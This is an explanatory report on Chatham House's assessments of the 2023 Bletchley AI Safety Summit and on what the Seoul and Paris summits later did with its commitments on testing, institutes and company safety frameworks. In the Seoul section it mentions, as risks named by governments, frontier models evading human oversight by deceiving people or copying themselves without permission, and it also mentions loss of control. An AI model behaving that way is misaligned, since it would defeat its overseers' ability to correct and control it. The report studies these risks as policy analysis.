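# Chatham House's assessments of the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit

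## What the Bletchley summit agreed

Chatham House (the Royal Institute of International Affairs) is an independent policy institute in London. Staff from three of its programmes (UK in the World, the Digital Society Initiative and International Security) commented on the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. A week before the summit, in *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), the institute predicted that governments would begin to cooperate but would not agree new international rules, which is roughly what happened.

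### Why the summit dealt with frontier AI

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the summit on 7 June 2023, during a visit to Washington. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited a warning from the week before, in which dozens of experts had compared the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. The government also argued that Britain was well placed to host because it ranked third in AI, behind the US and China, and could act faster after leaving the EU.

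Sunak explained his reasoning more fully on 26 October in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He argued that only the companies building the most powerful systems were testing their safety, and that competition pushed them to build the best models first. He also said that only governments could judge the risks to national security. But he did not want to rush into regulation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something nobody fully understood. Having ruled out early legislation at home, he was unlikely to seek an international treaty. He wanted governments to learn first, through a joint statement on the risks and an international panel of experts.

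Other governments were also acting on AI at the time. On 30 October US President Joe Biden signed an executive order meant to make AI safer and more trustworthy, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023). In the same week the G7, under Japan's presidency, released a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI.

Officials had planned for around 100 participants, but about 150 attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). They included US Vice President Kamala Harris, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The government's list of confirmed attendees for the *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included OpenAI, Alibaba and Tencent, as well as critics of the industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. China's government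 also attended, although some in Sunak's party opposed inviting it.

The summit's subject was "frontier AI". In its introduction to the *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can do many kinds of task and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition sets no fixed threshold of computing power or skill, so what counts as frontier AI changes whenever a better model appears. In a discussion paper for the summit, the UK government (2023) gave the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as the main examples at the time. The organisers also left room for specialised systems with unusually dangerous abilities, which might exist in fields such as biology.

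Within that field they focused on two risks. These were misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against the values and intentions of the people it is supposed to serve. Bias, misinformation and mass automation stayed largely off the agenda. The government held that domestic policy and existing bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the Global Partnership on AI could deal with these issues better, though it did not deny that they mattered. Some civil society groups thought the resulting focus was too narrow.

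The first day's discussions were more measured than the earlier talk of extinction. According to the UK government's record of the eight roundtables, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants judged that GPT-4-class models made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors. The group on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, concluded that current systems were relatively easy to control and posed no existential risk, but that there was not enough evidence to rule out such a risk from future systems. It also raised the possibility of pausing some frontier development. Another group, chaired by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, returned to the harms that the organisers had left to other forums, and described the societal risks of frontier AI as an existential threat to democracy and human rights.

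### The Bletchley Declaration

On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They included the US, China, India, Brazil, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. New Zealand, which the UK government had listed as an attendee, joined on 23 October 2024.

The signatories first acknowledged the risks of AI in general, in areas where people already encounter it, such as housing, employment, health and justice. They affirmed the need to address fairness, privacy, bias and human oversight, and noted the danger of manipulated or deceptive content. They then turned to frontier AI, where they saw substantial risks from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control", partly because nobody fully understood what the models could do. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the power of frontier systems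 to amplify disinformation. In strong language for a text that both Washington and Beijing endorsed, they accepted that the most capable models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring the safety of their systems, including through testing and evaluation. They encouraged "all relevant actors", including these developers, to provide "context-appropriate" transparency and accountability about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities, but no government committed to requiring this transparency.

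The governments made two sets of commitments. First, they would identify the safety risks that concern them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, updating it as capabilities grow. Second, each would build its own policies according to risk, and they would cooperate where that suited them. The second set also covers more transparency from private developers, better testing tools and more expertise inside government. The countries also resolved to support an international research network on frontier AI safety, and to use existing forums and future summits to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks.

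The Declaration does not oblige states to pass laws or companies to hand over models for inspection. It sets no deadlines, and the only date it gives for future action is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again. It creates no body to check whether countries keep their word and no penalty if they do not. The signatories also recognised the value of a "pro-innovation" approach and accepted that their policies might differ with national circumstances, which leaves a government free to do very little. This looseness probably helped so many countries agree, but it also meant that the Declaration's value depended almost entirely on what governments did next.

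### The safety-testing statement

On the second day, the UK government issued a separate statement as chair, *Safety Testing* (2023), to record what the participants in one session had accepted. It had far fewer backers than the Declaration, though commentators, and at times British ministers, have treated the two as one document.

The EU and ten countries took part in the testing agreement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The participating companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China, India and Brazil did not take part, nor did any African country. Rappler reported at the time that China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, had signed the Declaration on the Wednesday, but that China was absent on the Thursday and did not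 sign the testing agreement.

In his closing remarks, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak said that every nation at the summit had signed the Declaration, but that "like-minded governments and AI companies" had reached the agreement on testing. A week later, however, technology minister Paul Scully's written statement to Parliament, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), listed the testing agreement among measures that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed, without naming the countries behind it.

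Accounts of what was agreed also vary. In the statement itself, the participants agreed that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, especially for capabilities that threaten national security or public safety. Developers remained responsible for designing and running safety tests. Governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders also evaluate models developed in their countries. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results with countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so safely. Shared standards would follow "in due course".

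The UK government went further in the Chair's Summary, writing that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing of the next generation of models" before release, and that the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, went further still in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, describing an agreement for developers to submit their models to testing. The statement contains no such duty. A company that released a model without government testing would not have violated it, though it would have gone back on what the British hosts understood it to have promised.

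Each government took responsibility for models developed on its own territory, and most of the leading developers were American, so in practice much of the plan depended on the US. Some of those who backed the statement thought it needed further measures to support it. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, commented that "voluntary commitments are good but will not be meaningful without more accountability", in reactions that the UK government published with *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. In the same collection, von der Leyen called for an investigation of every significant incident caused by errors or misuse of AI, a measure the plan did not include.

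### The British and American institutes

To test frontier models, governments needed people who could examine them. Britain had already begun to build this expertise in its Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with £100 million of funding. On 2 November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a permanent body under the same chair, Ian Hogarth, as the UK government announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute was to test new models before and after release, research AI safety and share what it learned. It would cover a wider range of risks than the summit's agenda, from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of human control.

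Unlike most of what the summit produced, the first milestone for Britain's AI Safety Institute had a rough timetable. The institute was to have its evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, some of which companies expected to deploy in 2024. It would have priority access to a new national supercomputer, and it began with partnerships with its new American counterpart and with Singapore. It needed the companies' consent to access their models, and Sunak welcomed their agreement to deepen the "privileged access" that Britain already had.

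During the summit, the US Department of Commerce announced in *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023) that it would create the American institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute would help develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. It would also support the duties that Biden's executive order had just given the department. So the institute came out of domestic policy and would probably have been created without Bletchley, although the summit provided an occasion to announce it and a British partner.

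### The scientific report

Sunak had proposed a global panel of experts, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science for governments. The summit settled on a smaller, quicker project, a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report, which later became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio had been a guest on a Chatham House panel the week before the summit.

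The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio and a group of academics would summarise existing research and identify where more was needed. They would not produce new findings or make recommendations on policy or regulation. Representatives of the countries at the summit and other partner countries would advise them, and Britain would provide the secretariat. The first report was due before the next summit.

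All the countries at Bletchley, including China, supported the report, and the government's list for the report also includes Mexico, which the Declaration does not. The ban on policy advice may partly explain this broad support, since a government could back the report without accepting in advance that it should lead to any particular rule.

### The next hosts

South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit about a year after Bletchley. The UK government announced both on the first day, in *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). Gill thought the whole package would have seemed near the most anyone could plausibly expect two weeks earlier, but called the summit's aims narrow.

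The participants left some harder questions unresolved and agreed to return to them at later summits. According to the Chair's Summary, several participants wanted governments to give the companies' voluntary commitments a legal or regulatory basis in due course. Others suggested that developers should in some circumstances have to prove a model safe before deploying it, with the model presumed dangerous until then, or that governments should begin testing while a model was still in training. Participants also debated whether openly released models helped or harmed safety.

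## What Chatham House's experts asked for and how they judged the result

Chatham House did most of its writing about Bletchley before the summit opened. In *Can Britain write the AI rulebook?*, a September 2023 article for its magazine, Olivia O'Sullivan, director of the institute's UK in the World Programme, urged Britain to take on a "problem-solving role" in AI governance. Two expert comments, which are short opinion pieces by the institute's staff and associates, followed in October. The first, on 26 October, described what would make the summit a success, and the second, on 30 October, discussed the invitation to China.

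### Four tests of success

In its comment of 26 October, Chatham House set a modest standard for the summit and Britain's new AI Safety Institute. It asked whether they could create a shared international understanding of the major risks. It said they should also offer models for closing gaps in what governments know about AI, and start a process that gave "due prominence" to the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East) and to other states with little AI capacity.

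The fourth test was momentum after the event, both abroad and in Britain. According to the comment, it would be a good sign if the next host was another AI power of Britain's rank, or if it formed a partnership with countries that had no AI capacity of their own.

All this followed from how companies were developing the technology. A few labs in a few countries were building the most powerful models, and most governments had little idea what was going on inside them. Governments had led in nuclear power and space, but private companies led in AI, so rules would have to bind the firms whose knowledge the rule-makers needed. Britain lacked the market size that often lets the EU impose such rules, so a "London effect" would have to come from bringing people together and setting an example.

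Apart from the choice of host, the tests are loosely defined. For example, governments might "share an understanding" of a risk by signing the same paragraph about it, or by taking the much harder step of agreeing on how likely it is and how much to spend on preventing it.

### Models for an international body

The same comment also discussed four existing bodies that governments might one day copy. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors access to the materials that nuclear power requires. An AI equivalent would monitor the inputs to powerful models. Sceptics reply that the nuclear system is under strain, and that the inputs to AI are much less specific than nuclear material.

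At the institute's members' event before the summit, Bengio was more hopeful about tracking inputs. According to Chatham House's transcript, he said that only about three companies in the world could make the necessary chips, and that fewer than a handful could train the largest models. A government could therefore hold up a purchase of, say, 20,000 processors until it had taken a closer look. This argument would weaken if more firms learned to make the chips, or if dangerous models came to need fewer of them.

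The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) checks the rules states enforce at home and certifies the states that meet international standards. For AI, a small group of countries could agree on minimum standards and restrict trade in AI with everyone else. This would give the standards some force and outsiders a reason to join. But the founders, probably the countries already ahead in AI, would write the rules.

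A UN working group on information technology and cybersecurity is far more open and takes contributions from outside government. It has pushed governments to build their expertise and to say publicly what they consider responsible behaviour, but it has no comparable means of enforcement.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) was the model closest to Britain's plans. The comment suggested that the AI Safety Institute might be the forerunner of a similar independent, expert-led body that would tell governments how fast AI was developing and how large the risks were. Critics of the IPCC call it slow, and its findings are not binding.

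The comment did not favour one type of regime. Any regime has to trade off openness to all against speed, and broad support against the power to enforce. These trade-offs are harder for frontier AI, because a group of only the countries that build it could move quickly but would exclude most of the people the technology might harm.

### The argument over inviting China

Liz Truss, a former prime minister from Sunak's own party, wrote to ask him to reconsider China's invitation to the summit. She wanted Britain to work with its allies and not with "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy". Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) supported the invitation, but conceded that it might seem to contradict British policy.

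That policy was fairly hostile. The government's latest security strategy called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge". Britain had kept the Chinese company Huawei out of its 5G network and joined its allies in blaming Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange. The US had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Britain was under some pressure to stay close to American policy. A day after the new controls, President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for cooperation and opposed "unilateral coercive measures".

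The comment's case for the invitation was mostly practical. China was among the leading AI countries and had already written detailed rules for new technologies that would have effects abroad. Britain also seemed to want China in a proposed global research body, which would otherwise look like another transatlantic project. The same security strategy also allowed for "open, constructive and predictable relations" with Beijing. Ministers gave similar reasons. In a written answer of 17 October, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *China* (2023), Scully said that Britain would protect its institutions, align with its partners and engage with China where that served the national interest. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, reports that Sunak's team also believed any agreement without China would mean far less.

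Two days before the summit, it was still unclear whether China would attend. *AI summit a litmus test for UK approach toward China* (2023), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, had linked the uncertainty to American chip controls. Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor and another guest at the members' event, worried more about China staying away than about it attending. Without China, she said, the summit might be a "cosy room" of American technology companies that already knew each other.

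The comment advised Britain to "play the long game" by winning over doubters at home and among its allies while remaining careful about the risks. It did not explain what this care would involve, such as which sessions Chinese officials should attend or what technical information Britain should keep from them. In the event, China joined the Declaration but not the testing agreement. This gave each side of the argument something, whether or not the organisers planned it. Beijing took part in agreeing on principles, while a group closer to the one Truss wanted took charge of the work that might involve examining models.

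Beijing's reasons for taking part are harder to determine. Around the time of the summit, a paper voicing concern about advanced AI came out of China, where people express such worries less often than in the West. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall and Gordon (2023) that if Chinese officials had approved the paper, they might be genuinely concerned. But he thought joining AI safety discussions might also benefit Beijing in other ways, at the very least by giving China time to develop its own AI.

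### Frontier risks and present harms

O'Sullivan chaired the members' event and asked the panel whether the summit was focusing on the right things. The five panellists were guests and did not speak for the institute.

Bengio argued for the focus on frontier AI. He said AI systems were not yet as good at programming as the best humans, but might be within a few years, and would then pose clear dangers to cybersecurity. Existing systems already made it easy to design toxic chemicals. Many of these risks stemmed from the unsolved technical problem of building an AI system that would reliably behave as intended. Companies were nevertheless racing each other to build stronger systems. Bengio's list of risks was longer than the summit's and included damage to democracy, financial systems and job markets.

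Bengio wanted governments to act without waiting for a treaty. They could start by registering the largest models and licensing their developers, with the power to withdraw a licence if a system proved unsafe. He also favoured making companies more liable for harm, to give them a financial reason to spend more on safety.

Francine Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society, found the summit's focus "a bit too narrow". She said algorithms were already part of everyday life and British regulators probably lacked the capacity to oversee them. In her view, governments knew how to fix that and should get on with it. Before the summit, the institute had asked for a definition of AI safety broad enough to cover harms such as discrimination in sifting job applications. Bennett compared AI with cars. Governments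 want cars not to crash, but they also make rules about emissions, seatbelts and parking, and no single number measures all the harm cars do.

Bennett thought that the two sides would want many of the same outcomes, and that the two kinds of risk were intertwined because understanding the models better would help in dealing with both. The sides differed mainly over priorities. Katie O'Donovan of Google UK suggested that British regulators were already dealing with the broader risks, which would leave the summit free to concentrate on the frontier. Her argument fails if Bennett was right about the regulators' capacity.

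Joyce Hakmeh, then deputy director of Chatham House's International Security Programme, also questioned what the planned AI Safety Institute and a global research body would add to existing initiatives. Bengio, who had led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI for two years, replied that safety was not yet "on the radar screen of any organisation". That gap is perhaps the best argument for a summit focused narrowly on safety, since other forums were at least discussing bias and discrimination.

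The best argument on Bennett's side came after the summit from Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who had attended the first day. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, Martin recalled that governments had prepared for a "Cyber 9/11" that never came, while paying less attention to the flaws in ordinary software that let criminals and spies steal data on an industrial scale. This is only one precedent, but it shows that a government can neglect everyday harm while preparing for a catastrophe. Martin still accepted that somebody should monitor the existential risks of AI.

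Other critics were harsher. Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit review* reported that more than 100 trade unions and civil society organisations had called the summit a "missed opportunity" in an open letter. Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation told a parallel event that talk of extinction had no scientific basis and helped developers to evade responsibility. Such talk may help developers in this way even if the danger is real. Russ Shaw of London Tech Advocates, an industry network, welcomed the focus on future risks because governments so often get "caught up in the here and now".

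### What the experts said afterwards

On 3 November, the day after the summit, O'Sullivan and Alex Krasodomski of the Digital Society Initiative discussed it with Lucy Fisher of the *Financial Times* on Chatham House's weekly podcast. The episode, *Can world leaders regulate AI before it's too late?* (2023), lasts about half an hour. Its short written description does not give either expert's verdict. The episode notes list the two October comments as further reading.

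No written assessment by the institute from November or December 2023 has been found. Two weeks after the summit, *Data Policy Digest* (2023), a newsletter from the British campaign group Connected by Data, listed dozens of articles and reactions. The only one from Chatham House was the comment on China, which the newsletter listed among the pieces from before the summit. So the written record consists mostly of criteria that the institute's experts set beforehand.

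Bronwen Maddox, the institute's director, later wrote about the summit in the foreword to a collection of essays on AI, but discussed Sunak's decision to interview Elon Musk on the second day rather than the agreements. The foreword describes "some trepidation" about a prime minister asking the questions and a technology executive answering them. Maddox saw the interview as a sign of how much power technology companies now have, though the foreword also gives examples of states that still constrain them, such as the American controls on chip exports. The interview fit poorly with the hope, expressed in the October comment, of bringing powerful AI under global governance and out of the hands of private companies.

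### The November results against the October tests

Since no Chatham House expert is on record as having applied the four tests, the marks given here are not the institute's.

The summit partly succeeded in building a shared understanding. Governments as far apart as those of the US and China accepted in writing that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, though nothing obliged them to. But they did not agree on how seriously to take that possibility. Martin saw a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" at Bletchley between people who feared extinction, people who thought the dangers were slight, and a middle group, including Martin, who expected a series of separate and manageable problems.

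The summit did better on governments' knowledge gaps. The comment had described Britain's AI Safety Institute as a possible forerunner of an IPCC for AI, but the institute became a testing body, and Bengio's report summarised the science instead. A government without its own experts could learn from the report what researchers knew in general, but to find out about a particular model it would still depend on Britain, the US or the developer. Julian David of the trade association techUK saw the danger and told Computer Weekly that powerful countries should not dominate the testing regimes.

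The result for the Global South was weaker. According to *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda were among the countries invited to the first day, but only some participants took part in the leaders' session on the second. The paper measures a country's involvement by its power to shape the agenda, negotiate, influence the outcome, and draft or sign documents. All seven countries signed the Declaration, but Britain had chosen the agenda and none of them joined the testing agreement. Britain and its partners announced £80 million for AI projects, with a focus on Africa, which might help people use AI but gave their governments no more say over it. China's vice minister Wu Zhaohui used the summit to call for a greater voice for developing countries, according to ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized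 global divides*.

On momentum, the summit passed the part of the test that is easiest to check, because South Korea and France both fit the comment's description of a similar AI power. Neither host announced a partnership with a country that lacked AI capacity. In Britain, the government had its new institute, but its legislative plans in the King's Speech later that November included no AI regulation, which a parliamentary committee criticised. Bennett had already told PoliticsHome that effective governance "must be backed by legislation".

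### A favourable and a hostile verdict

Outside Chatham House, opinions of the summit appeared quickly and varied widely. Martin thought it "a very good idea" that Britain had on the whole carried out well. *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, a scathing article in the daily publication of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the Declaration as a jumble of "commonplace platitudes".

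Both writers found the documents short on detail, and neither thought the summit had created binding rules, but they compared it with different things. Martin compared it with having no summit and letting AI develop without any serious discussion between governments. Governments had failed to hold such a discussion about the internet a generation earlier, and Martin thought this failure was still leading to cyberattacks and other harms. The Lowy article compared Bletchley with what governments had already agreed elsewhere. All 193 UNESCO members had adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the OECD had its own principles, so the article argued that another statement of good intentions added little.

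Martin's "nothing" is too bleak, because governments were acting in the autumn of 2023, as Biden's executive order and the G7's code of conduct show. But the Lowy article's comparison leaves out the scientific report and the two future summits, the parts of the package most likely to outlast the week. Martin particularly valued the summits' dates, because officials and companies tend to act when they have a deadline.

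Martin and the Lowy article also assessed China's presence differently. Martin argued that no set of rules could be called global unless China signed it, and that leaving China out would not have slowed its development of AI. The Lowy article called the appearance of American and Chinese officials on one stage a "good omen", but hardly a new one after the UNESCO agreement. It called the testing agreement more promising, provided that the companies really cooperated, but questioned how global any testing could be without China and its companies.

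The experts disagreed most about Britain's standing. The Lowy article described Britain as caught between the EU and the US, and its summit as upstaged by the executive order Biden issued two days before it began. Martin suggested that the summit might have pushed the Americans into acting, which is also consistent with the order's timing.

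## How the Bletchley commitments fared in Seoul and Paris

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, six months after Bletchley. It produced a declaration by leaders with an annex on safety research, a statement by ministers, and a set of promises by AI companies.

### What governments signed in Seoul

On the first day, the leaders of the EU and the ten countries that had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley agreed the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). They treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety, and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. In the annex, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), they acknowledged the Bletchley testing statement and called for coordinated research based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity".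 According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the governments also agreed to launch an international network of safety institutes, a more definite plan than anything in the Bletchley Declaration.

Ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a second text the next day, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The seven Global South countries discussed earlier all signed except Brazil. They now recognised that governments had an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed on their territory. Most of them had no frontier developers to evaluate, so this required very little of them.

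The ministers also described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley Declaration had. They recognised that severe risks could come from a model able to help non-state actors build or use chemical or biological weapons, or from one able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit in France.

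The British hosts again described the result more strongly than the text did. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", but the ministers had only said they hoped to have proposals to discuss.

### What the companies promised

Unlike the Bletchley testing statement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments gave companies a deadline. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists 16 signatories. They include all the companies from the testing agreement and seven others: Cohere, G42, IBM, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

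Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the French summit. The company would assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without further safeguards, and explain how it had chosen them. It would also describe those safeguards and say what it would do if a model reached a threshold. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

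The promise is strongly worded, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own models have reached them. The commitments create no inspector or penalty. Home governments contribute "as appropriate", and a company has to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. It can withhold sensitive commercial information from the public, and it can change its approach if it explains why.

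### How many companies kept the promise

The UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by METR, an American research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 20 signatories. It also reports that twelve companies had published a framework, which is the latest reliable count.

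Ten of those twelve were among the original 16 signatories. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, signed later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Inflection and Mistral had also taken part in the testing agreement at Bletchley.

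Many of the companies that did publish frameworks published them late or left them incomplete at first. A week after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the original signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Still, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before Seoul. The other nine companies published theirs afterwards, and the summit's deadline probably led some of them to publish sooner.

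The frameworks also vary in what they commit a company to do. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve and for halting development in eight. Cohere's framework has neither, although the commitment to stop was the most demanding part of the Seoul text. Three frameworks lack thresholds based on a model's capabilities, but this does not necessarily breach the Seoul commitments, which allow companies to define thresholds in other ways.

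In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers said may be natural in a young field. They also found the commitments too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept them, which is a serious weakness in documents meant to make companies accountable.

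The legal footing that some participants at Bletchley had wanted has begun to appear outside the summits. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, and signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to define measurable tiers of risk. A company that ignores its framework in California now risks breaking the law, a consequence the Seoul text could not have imposed.

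### The turn in Paris

France called its meeting on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and chaired it with India. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI, according to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI*. He also called for rules and a "framework of trust", but the summit's main subjects were now access to AI, its uses and its effects on the economy.

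The final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), had six priorities, including narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, protecting jobs and making AI environmentally sustainable. Some founding members of a new "public interest" platform were to support shared data, open models and technical help for poorer countries. Governments also discussed AI's energy use for the first time at one of these summits, and welcomed an observatory to track it with the International Energy Agency.

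The Paris statement has one short paragraph on safety. In it, the signatories praised Bletchley and Seoul, noted the companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity". Disinformation, the only specific risk in the paragraph, was one the Bletchley organisers had mostly left to other forums. The statement does not mention frontier AI, loss of control or the severe-risk thresholds that ministers had hoped to discuss by then.

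News reports and analyses give between 58 and 61 signatories. The list that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, which makes 60, so the figure of 58 counts only countries. CSIS, in *France's AI Action Summit*, counted 61 countries and regional blocs. The French presidency had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, so the counts may differ partly because they were made at different times.

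The wider list of signatories brought more of the Global South into the process. Seven African countries signed in Paris, compared with three that signed the ministerial statement in Seoul, and India co-chaired the Paris meeting. But the text they signed contained much less about frontier AI than the Bletchley Declaration.

### Why the US and Britain refused

The US and the UK, which had announced the first safety institutes, did not sign the Paris statement. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that the US did not immediately explain its decision. Most accounts have taken its reasons from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* adds that Vance objected to cooperating with China, a fellow participant. It also links the refusal to the statement's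 language on inclusive AI, an interpretation based on the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes.

Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite. A government spokesperson told the *Financial Times* that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance", and the government also thought it dealt too lightly with national security. Another spokesperson said Britain would sign only what was in its national interest. The minister Alex Norris denied that the government was siding with the United States.

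Britain's explanation for not signing the Paris text fits the record, because national security had been central to Sunak's case for Bletchley and the text had little on it. But Britain could have signed and asked for more, as some participants did with the testing agreement in 2023. Because it refused on the same day as the US, it was hard to tell whether Britain wanted stronger governance or wanted to avoid offending Washington.

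### What China signed

Chinese officials, academics and companies attended the Seoul summit in person, and China took part in the ministers' discussions on safety. It signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministerial statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* notes that China did not rule out taking part in future, and it signed in Paris nine months later.

| Text | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
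| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley testing agreement, 2023 | Did not join | Joined |
| Seoul Declaration, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Signed | Did not sign |

China signed the two texts that consisted mostly of general principles but did not join those on government testing or thresholds for severe risk. The summit documents do not explain why. The format of the leaders' session might account for one absence, but not for China's absence from the ministerial statement, since it had joined that day's talks.

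Chinese companies went further than their government. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three had published a framework, which is consistent with METR's list. Five of the other seventeen signatories had not published one either.

Some Chinese firms had meanwhile made separate AI Safety Commitments at home. A January 2025 commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found them strikingly similar to the Seoul text, with promises to test for severe threats and be open about what models can do. China also created a counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. In research published that June, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that the Chinese government backed the association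 mainly to join global discussions, and that the government's more immediate priority was economic growth through AI.

This record partly supports the 2023 argument for inviting China. Chinese officials kept attending, and Chinese companies adopted much of the same language on safety, though Beijing might have done this anyway if it mainly wanted to be included. The invitation did not bring China into joint testing, so the later summits never showed whether Britain could share that work with China safely. The argument also assumed that China was the power most likely to stay away, but in Paris China signed the summit statement and the US did not.

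### The two institutes after Bletchley

Britain's AI Safety Institute grew quickly and announced an office in San Francisco around the time of the Seoul summit. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept it but renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Ministers said it would focus on serious security risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its original remit and brought it closer to the Bletchley summit's agenda.

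AISI has done much of what the British government promised in 2023. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and it tests some models before release. In 2026 it announced agreements to work with Germany and with Australia's safety institute.

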